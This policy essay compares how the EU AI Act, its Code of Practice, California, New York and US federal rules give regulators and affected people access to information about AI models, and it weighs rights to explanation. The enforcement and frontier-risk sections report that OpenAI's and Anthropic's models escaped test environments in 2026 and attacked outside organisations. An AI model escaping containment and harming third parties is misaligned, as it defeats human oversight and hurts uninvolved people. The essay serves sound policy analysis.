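| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

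The form has no column for the public, and developers who sign the Code are only "encouraged to consider" whether they can publish some of the information. The AI Office receives information from the form only when it requests particular items. It has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, for example when they are checking a high-risk product built on another company's model.

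The downstream column omits bias measures, which matters in the analyst's case. The company that sells the screening product has to document potentially discriminatory impacts, but the form does not entitle it to the model developer's account of how it dealt with bias in the training data. The company can ask for more information if it needs it to comply with the Act, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days, though it may still protect its trade secrets. The company will probably have to find most of the bias by testing its own product.

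The form also has no field for the model's test results or for anything known about how the model produces its outputs. Developers of the most capable models have to report test results elsewhere.

### The report on a model with systemic risk

Article 55 places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

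The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into a procedure. It covers four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A model that made hiring software across Europe unfair to older people might pose such a risk, but the developer makes that judgement first.

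The results go into a model report. The developer describes the model and how it should behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything). The developer must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report contains all relevant test results, how the developer obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can judge for itself what happened. Finally, the developer describes the safety measures and their limits, includes any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines plans for the next six months.

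The AI Office should receive this report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. By contrast, a regulator sees the file on the screening product only on request. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer should give the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

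Developers publish a summary of the report for the public only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material.

### What the Code requires on interpretability and access

The safety chapter lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as one of many possible sources of systemic risk, but it does not define how much explainability would be appropriate or use the word "interpretability".

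Its most specific passage on model internals requires that evaluators have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its "activations, gradients, logits" and other raw outputs. Activations are the intermediate values described earlier, gradients show how a small change in one quantity would alter another, and logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next pieces of text. Access to these is a large part of white-box access. Evaluators should also be able to see the model's chain of thought and use a version with the fewest safety measures. But the developer initially decides what is appropriate, and may weigh access against the risk of theft.

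The other references mostly concern the chain of thought. The chapter recommends reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings' and legible by evaluators" as one way to make tests valid. It also mentions filtering out training data that could lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", and one of its examples of a change worth reporting is a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans". So Samwald and colleagues treated faithfulness as a safety problem, but they did not require developers to measure it or to use mechanistic interpretability.

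That may have been sensible, because mandating a particular technique in 2025 could have committed developers to something that did not work or soon became obsolete. The chapter calls for evaluations at or beyond the state of the art, so a method shown to work could become required without a change to the Code. The weakness is that developers can meanwhile satisfy the Code with tests of behaviour alone.

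Independent outside evaluators must take part in the evaluations before release, with the same standard of access as internal teams. A developer doesn't need them if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty. For most risks and methods, the chapter describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for the evaluation itself.

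After release, additional independent evaluators should get free access to the model and, where available, its chain of thought. The chapter doesn't mention activations or gradients for this later work, and access through an ordinary programming interface can be enough. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. The model report must state what access the evaluators had, so the AI Office can at least tell whether anyone outside the company examined the model's internals.

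### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

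The Commission can demand access that goes further than anything in the Code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it require access to source code, to the weights and to the computers that host the model, as well as "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The power to modify matters for research because an investigator can change an activation and watch the output to test whether that activation caused the behaviour. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logging that would show what the inspectors did.

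The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission has to specify in advance what access it wants. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any contract they had with an AI model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This seems reasonable, but it may rule out some of the best-qualified people, since developers hire many of the specialists who test frontier models.

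In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It may temporarily keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The office is small for this task. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported plans for 38 more people to monitor AI companies. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, and people who work with AI providers can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool (European Commission,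 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

### The first cases

The first known test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers test models in environments the models can't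 escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has used its power to request information in these cases but has not used its power to look inside a model.

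The companies have a serious legal defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of breaches happened during tests. Some lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

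The outcome may depend on whether the models had already been released. If a company was testing a model it had already released, it can hardly rely on the words "prior to their being placed on the market". If the model was unreleased, the defence looks stronger. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and breaking into a real company affected the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep their models inside a simulated one. Under the Code, developers should manage risks before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law. If the companies win this argument, the Commission will have strong powers to inspect models on the market but much weaker powers over the period when these breaches occurred.

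### California and New York

American states have taken a different approach to who should read the documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part.

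Anyone can read these documents, whereas in the EU the fullest version goes to the AI Office. Because the documents are published, developers can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries could cover systems that the public has never seen, where the EU's powers are in doubt. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million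 per violation. But SB 53 gives no California agency a power like the Commission's to demand a model's weights and examine them.

The governor and legislature agreed on amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, so New York's regulators will learn of most incidents sooner than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

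Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires interpretability research or specifies how developers should look inside a model. Both laws focus on catastrophe, so they also don't cover the regulator's questions about the CV-ranking product. A model could disadvantage thousands of applicants without raising an issue under either law, though discrimination law would apply.

### Federal access before release

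The federal government relies on testing models before the public can use them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing, but events that month suggested that companies could not safely refuse to take part. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

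Outsiders can't tell how well this testing works. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose details. Government testers may be learning things about these models that no public document contains, but without a published standard that a model has to meet, nobody else can check whether the government applies one consistently.

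Members of Congress have proposed replacing this arrangement with legislation. The most unusual proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already work. A resident evaluator could follow a model through training and talk to the engineers, while an inspector who relies on a finished report sees only what its writers chose to include. But evaluators who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook. The draft has one Republican supporter, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Two other bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also create a federal regulator for frontier models, and Schiff's would require approval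 before release.

| Regime | Who receives what | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems: technical file (Article 11) | National authorities can demand the file; notified bodies read it for some biometric systems and regulated products | Written before sale, then usually read only on request | A short database entry |
| EU, high-risk systems: instructions (Article 13) | Deployers receive the instructions for use | With the system | The instructions, for most listed uses |
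| EU, all general-purpose models (Article 53) | AI Office and national authorities receive documentation; downstream companies receive a shorter set | Authorities on request; downstream companies without asking | A summary of the training content |
| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | AI Office receives the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
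| California, SB 53 | Public receives the framework and transparency report; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries on internal use | Report at release; most incidents within 15 days; summaries normally every three months | The framework and report, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public receives the safety framework; state authorities receive incident reports | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The framework, with redactions |
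| US federal framework | Federal government receives access to models | Up to 30 days before release | No details of the framework |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies | Mostly 18 months after enactment, if Congress passes it | Depends on the final text |

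## The case for putting the affected person first

A regulator could have the full file on the screening product and the full report on the model while the analyst had only a two-line rejection. People who would put the affected person first think this gets the priorities wrong, because the analyst has to live with the decision. Their three main arguments, based on respect, planning and the correction of errors, each support a somewhat different kind of explanation.

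### Respect

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why colleagues had lost their jobs. After the firings, a maths teacher named Sarah Bax asked how anyone could justify using a measure they could not explain to judge people. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the case and Bax's question in *The Right to Explanation*.

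Bax's complaint would stand even if every rating had been accurate. It rests on three premises:

- An organisation has power over something important in a person's life, and the person can't realistically avoid it.
- Such power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can find out how the organisation uses it, and can challenge that use.
- A decision that nobody can explain allows them to do neither.

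The philosopher Seth Lazar defends something close to the second premise. According to MINT Research's summary of his paper on legitimacy, authority and democracy, he argues that governing power must be widely known and open to challenge, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

A government might meet that requirement by publishing good documentation for everyone, which would not put the affected person first. The argument also needs the premise that the organisation owes its reasons to each person individually. This is plausible. A court that published excellent sentencing statistics but never told a defendant why it had convicted her would still have failed her. The premise is weaker for a bank that rejects a job applicant, because the applicant can try other banks.

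### Planning and accountability

Vredenburgh relies more on what people can do with an explanation than on respect. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish a right, she has to show that it protects an important interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable.

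Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., who is arrested in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge, can do none of this. He can't show that he is innocent, and he couldn't have avoided the arrest by behaving differently. She applies the argument to any public or private hierarchical institution that people cannot realistically avoid, and to human bureaucracies as well as software.

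Vredenburgh then asks whether evidence of unfairness could replace an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. But Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have known that the score gave them grounds for complaint. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer used the score.

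Detailed explanations are hard to understand, simple ones may leave out what matters, and tailoring one to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules and free experts to help them use it. An Australian welfare algorithm, for example, estimated what people had earned each fortnight by spreading their yearly income evenly, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. When Indiana automated decisions on welfare eligibility, people needed expert help because they received denial notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

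Vredenburgh asks for less information about the individual decision than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. She would rule out opaque procedures for high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or withhold something people are entitled to. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits, and she treats one employer's decision about one application as less serious than a credit decision. The analyst's claim to an explanation is therefore fairly weak. Behm's experience is a reason to strengthen it, because if many employers buy the same test, a single flaw can shut someone out of a whole line of work.

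### Correcting errors

The Australian mistake was in the rule, so publishing the rule exposed it. If the screening software recorded the analyst's parental leave as unemployment, the record is wrong even though the rules may be sensible. Only the analyst knows what happened that year, and an auditor reading the record would see nothing odd, since many applicants have been unemployed.

This supports a duty to explain if such errors are common and if people can't find them without help. On the first point, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, and typing errors have sometimes determined whether people got bail. If staff enter 1% of the factors wrongly and the errors are independent, about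 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. The 1% is an assumption, but even a much lower rate would affect many people.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note that someone may have to check tens of thousands of items if the company does not say which ones mattered. A CV is much shorter, and the analyst could check the whole extracted record, so access to the data might be enough without any explanation of the score. The case for an explanation is stronger in areas with large files, like credit.

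I think this is the best of the three arguments for putting the affected person first, because better system documentation cannot replace what that person knows. The argument is limited, though, because people have little incentive to report errors in their favour.

### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but they and Russell proposed that companies provide explanations anyway, in a form that avoids the hardest technical problem. The three wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. In their example, someone who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

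To find such a counterfactual, a computer starts with the person's data, x, and searches for altered data, x′, that would produce the desired score, y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The first term is large if the altered data miss the desired score, and increasing λ forces them closer to it. The second term, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. Wachter and colleagues add up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature usually varies. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result fits into a sentence.

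They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, law school admission test (LSAT) score and race. The data were known to produce models biased against black students. One white student would have had an average predicted grade with an LSAT score of 34. For one black student, the counterfactual was a score of 33.5 and being white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the factors the decision depended on. The choice of distance measure, d, also matters a lot. With a cruder measure, the method produced a counterfactual previous grade average of 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7.

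Wachter and colleagues propose giving people several counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human took part. The company would have to calculate them when it made the decision or keep a copy of the model to calculate them later. It could also promise to honour them, for instance by granting a loan to any applicant who reached the stated income within a certain period.

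If the counterfactuals are reliable, they serve planning and error correction well. If the bank told the analyst that a shorter period of unemployment would have put them in the top 30, the analyst would spot the mistake about parental leave. Counterfactuals do less for respect and accountability. Behm would have learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, but not why an employer should care about the test. Wachter and colleagues themselves say that counterfactuals are insufficient where people need to understand how a system works, and that they can't supply the statistical evidence needed to assess it for bias.

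### What advocates want from Article 86

Consumer groups want Article 86 of the AI Act to lead to enforcement. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets out the position of an umbrella body for more than 40 national consumer organisations. It asks the EU for guidelines that would do four things:

- clarify how Article 86 fits with the GDPR, so that people don't get contradictory information under different laws;
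- require explanations detailed enough to show a possible breach of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight, so that people can complain to the authorities;
- have deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse one;
- establish a two-step process in which a person first gets the explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, files a complaint.

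If guidelines prove insufficient, BEUC wants lawmakers to consider changing the law. That may be necessary, because Article 86 gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation, and guidelines alone probably can't turn that into a duty to provide one unasked. BEUC also hopes explanations will reveal biased data or poor validation, but a bank that bought its software usually won't know about either.

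Simona Demkova, a legal scholar at Leiden University, addresses that gap in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, written before the Court of Justice ruled on CK's phone contract. In her example, an immigration officer refuses someone permission to travel after a search in ETIAS, an EU database system. The officer could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying that the search had led to the refusal and that a human had checked the result. That wouldn't help the traveller mount a defence, and the officer couldn't say whether the system had profiled the traveller unlawfully. Demkova would therefore read the article as part of an integrated remedy, in which deployers must get the information they need from the provider and can ask whether their use of the system may have been discriminatory.

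For public authorities, she adds the duty to give reasons under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those reasons must be good enough for a person to mount a defence and for a court to review the decision. This seems the stronger half of the proposal, because the duty already exists. A private bank has no equivalent duty under the Charter, and Article 86 does not mention the provider.

### What this would mean for research

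On this view, researchers should judge an explanation by whether a layperson can use it. They could plant an error in applicants' records, give some of them an explanation, and count how many find the error and know what to do about it. An explanation that helped an engineer debug the model but didn't help applicants do this would fail.

The more radical implication is that organisations should not use models for important decisions if nobody can explain what the models do. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a philosophy blog post, argues that if an AI system's decisions can't be explained, that is a reason not to use the system rather than a reason to give up the right to an explanation. Rudin reached a similar position on technical grounds. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong some of the time, since a perfectly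 faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, nobody knows whether a given defendant's case is in the other 10%.

A simple model used to explain another can predict its results correctly for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not have depended on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a defendant who relied on the journalists' explanation might have contested the use of race instead of the factors that COMPAS used.

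Her alternative is to use models that people can read in full. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and fixing the data improved performance significantly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) therefore says that black boxes should not be used for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary".

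Most of this evidence comes from tables of data, whereas a CV is free text. Rudin was also writing before language models could read CVs competently. Her argument might still apply to part of the analyst's case. A language model could extract the facts from the CV, the applicant could check them, and a short published formula could turn them into a score. That would probably lose some information about good candidates, though researchers could measure how much.

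### Humans give unreliable reasons too

A recruiter who rejects someone after glancing at a CV may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. If we accept this from people, it may seem unfair to demand more from software. Industry participants disagreed about this when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted them with the Alan Turing Institute. In the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), some complained of "exceptionalism" about AI. Others replied that people tend to give explanations that suit themselves, and that AI should therefore meet a higher standard.

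One practical reason to side with the second group is that a company can rerun its software with one fact changed, but a recruiter can't reread a CV as if for the first time. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to human institutions, so in her view bad human explanations don't excuse unexplainable software. But the objection does weaken the case for banning such software, because applicants may gain very little if the decision goes back to recruiters who can't explain themselves either.

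Some philosophers doubt the right to explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, in a paper that MINT Research summarised in 2025, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Judging outcomes is a good way to find discrimination across thousands of applicants, but it won't show that a system misread one applicant's year of parental leave.

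### Would people rather have accuracy?

The best evidence on this question comes from two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, which van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population. The jurors spent two days hearing expert witnesses, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanation. They then spent two days considering four uses of AI, and voted in each case for one of three imaginary systems.

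| Use | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, the jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won. In recruitment, 27 of the 36 gave up at least ten percentage points of accuracy for some explanation. They wanted applicants to be able to improve and people to be able to spot bias, and they doubted that there was always one best person for the job. Fourteen of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system for recruitment, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

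van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation should vary by domain. That counts against a universal right, but not against one for job applicants. Article 86 happens to follow a similar line, since it covers hiring and leaves out AI in medical devices.

The medical votes may also overstate the preference for accuracy. The organisers forced a trade-off that Rudin thinks is often unnecessary. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney but not from a rejected job applicant, since the recruitment witnesses worked for an agency. The ICO acknowledged that its questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Some industry participants wondered whether jurors would have made the same choice if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

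Still, by the jurors' numbers, the fully explained system gets 25 out of 100 decisions wrong, while the unexplained one gets 5 wrong. To make up the difference on accuracy alone, people would have to use their explanations to get 20 of those 25 errors corrected.

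## The case for putting regulators first

An explanation corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected asks for it, understands it, spots the mistake and persuades the organisation to fix it. People who would put regulators first doubt that this will happen often enough. They want experts to examine the whole system, preferably before anyone uses it. They also point out that some of the worst things a frontier model could do don't involve a decision about a particular person.

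### The burden on individuals

In their influential paper *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argue that most people have too little time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation. They compare it to online consent, which is meant to give people control over their data. In practice, people tick a box under a privacy policy that they haven't read and can't negotiate, and the company gets legal cover for what it wanted to do anyway. They fear a similar "transparency fallacy", in which people have a right to explanations but gain almost no control from it.

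Even an applicant who understands the explanation can't change the system. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the analyst that the software marks people down for career gaps. The analyst may get their own application reconsidered, but the software will treat the next applicant the same way. Withdrawing one's data is unlikely to help either, unless a whole group does it together. The GDPR lets people demand erasure in some circumstances, but as Edwards and Veale note, a model learns from patterns across many people, so removing one person's data rarely makes much difference.

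Discrimination is also hard to see from a single case. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, add that most bias is inadvertent and may become visible only across all of a system's users. Researchers can struggle to find it even with the whole dataset. People could in theory pool their explanations, but that would take much better legal and technical means of acting together than Europeans had in 2018. Volunteers who installed software to track political adverts targeted at British voters got only a partial and unrepresentative picture. A pattern may also emerge too late to help the people it affects. Edwards and Veale cite American tools for predicting reoffending, whose bias against black people came to light after years of use.

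They wrote before the Court of Justice ruled in the case about CK's phone contract, so their doubts about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation are largely out of date. Their practical argument still holds, because even with a clearer right, the person who lost out has to do the work of using it.

Edwards and Veale would put more effort into getting systems right before launch. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance. In some cases they must also consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. Edwards and Veale also discuss sector-by-sector certification and the legal scholar Andrew Tutt's proposal for "an FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines.

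### A pattern that no explanation contains

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through the same screening product, which selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women for interviews. All 1,490 rejected applicants get a true explanation. A typical explanation is that the applicant has three years' experience and the job requires five.

The acceptance rate is 30% for men and 21% for women, and the ratio between them is

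(210 / 1,000) ÷ (300 / 1,000) = 0.70

Since 1978, American agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. This is the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The product would have had to accept 240 women to reach 0.80.

No rejected woman could learn this from her explanation. Even a true counterfactual, such as that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, wouldn't help. If all 790 rejected women compared their explanations, they would find only that they lacked experience. To calculate the ratio, they would need to know how many men and women applied and how many of each got interviews. Their right to see their own data doesn't cover those totals, but a regulator can ask for them.

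A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. Chance is an unlikely cause, because two groups of 1,000 with the same underlying acceptance rate would differ by this much less than once in 100,000 tries. With only ten applicants in each group, accepting three men and two women would give an even lower ratio, 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. The employer may also have a good reason for the requirement. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) explained in guidance on AI hiring tools that the law generally forbids a neutral test with unequal effects unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An investigator would therefore ask whether people with five years' experience do the job better than people with three, then look for a requirement that works as well and excludes fewer women.

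An investigator can compare acceptance rates even when nobody can explain the model, whether the product runs on a short formula or a frontier model. This is a considerable advantage over individual explanations, which are likely to be hardest to give truthfully when the model is most complex. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks civil rights law still applies the right test to such systems, which is whether they measure what the job requires.

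### Seeing a system and governing it

The totals are useful only to someone who can act on them. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system can therefore govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency, several of which affect ordinary people most. Disclosure may change nothing if a company can tolerate the embarrassment. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for transparency. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters.

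Other limits apply to experts too. When Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system could not say exactly where the fault was. An organisation can also bury important information by handing over too much, such as hundreds of reams of paper in response to a request for records. An inspector who has studied one version of a system may know little about the version that replaces it.

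Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the code. This supports putting regulators first only if they can experiment with a system, understand what happens and order changes, rather than just receive more documents. The European Commission has such powers over general-purpose models, at least on paper, which a rejected applicant lacks. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a "critical audience", which could be a university or a campaign group but has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

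### Risks without a decision about anyone

The argument from frontier risk applies however capable individuals are. A right to an explanation depends on there being a decision, a person it affects, and enough time to put things right afterwards. Many of the most serious risks from frontier models involve none of these.

An attacker could use a model to help break into a power company, and a hospital could lose electricity as a result. A patient there would not have been part of the model's input, no deployer would have made a decision about them, and the developer would not know they exist. Investigators might later learn something from an explanation of the model's answers, but the patient would have had no reason to ask for one before the outage.

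Loss of control raises the same problem. The organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during tests in 2026 had not applied for anything and had no decision to contest. A security failure may not even involve an output to explain. If a thief copies a model's weights, the harm comes from what the thief later does with the model on computers the developer can't see.

Edwards and Veale noticed a simpler version of this gap in 2018. A self-driving car might kill a pedestrian after processing only data about traffic and road conditions. Data protection law, including any right to an explanation, would not apply because the car had used no personal data.

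Individual complaints improve a system by trial and error. If a bank's hiring software misreads parental leave, the first complaint may lead the bank to fix the error for later applicants, and the bank can still interview the person who complained. This works tolerably well when each mistake is limited and reversible, but not when the first serious mistake could kill thousands of people. Someone with the power to delay the release has to look for that danger beforehand, on behalf of people nobody can yet identify.

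This argument shows that explanations to individuals can't control these risks, but it doesn't show that inspectors can, which depends on how much their tests reveal. It also doesn't weaken the analyst's claim against the bank, because refusing to explain a rejection doesn't make a power station safer. It does support giving regulators priority for scarce resources, such as researchers who can study a model's internals. On this view, an interpretability method is valuable if it helps an inspector decide whether a model is safe to release, even if a layperson can't understand the result.

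### Can regulators be trusted with the job?

Everything so far assumes a regulator that wants to find problems. The EEOC's recent history shows that this can change quickly. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) that the commission's guidelines on unequal outcomes were unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC itself planned to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines in November, effective January 2027.

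On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they would not have produced the ratio in the example. But the commission had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

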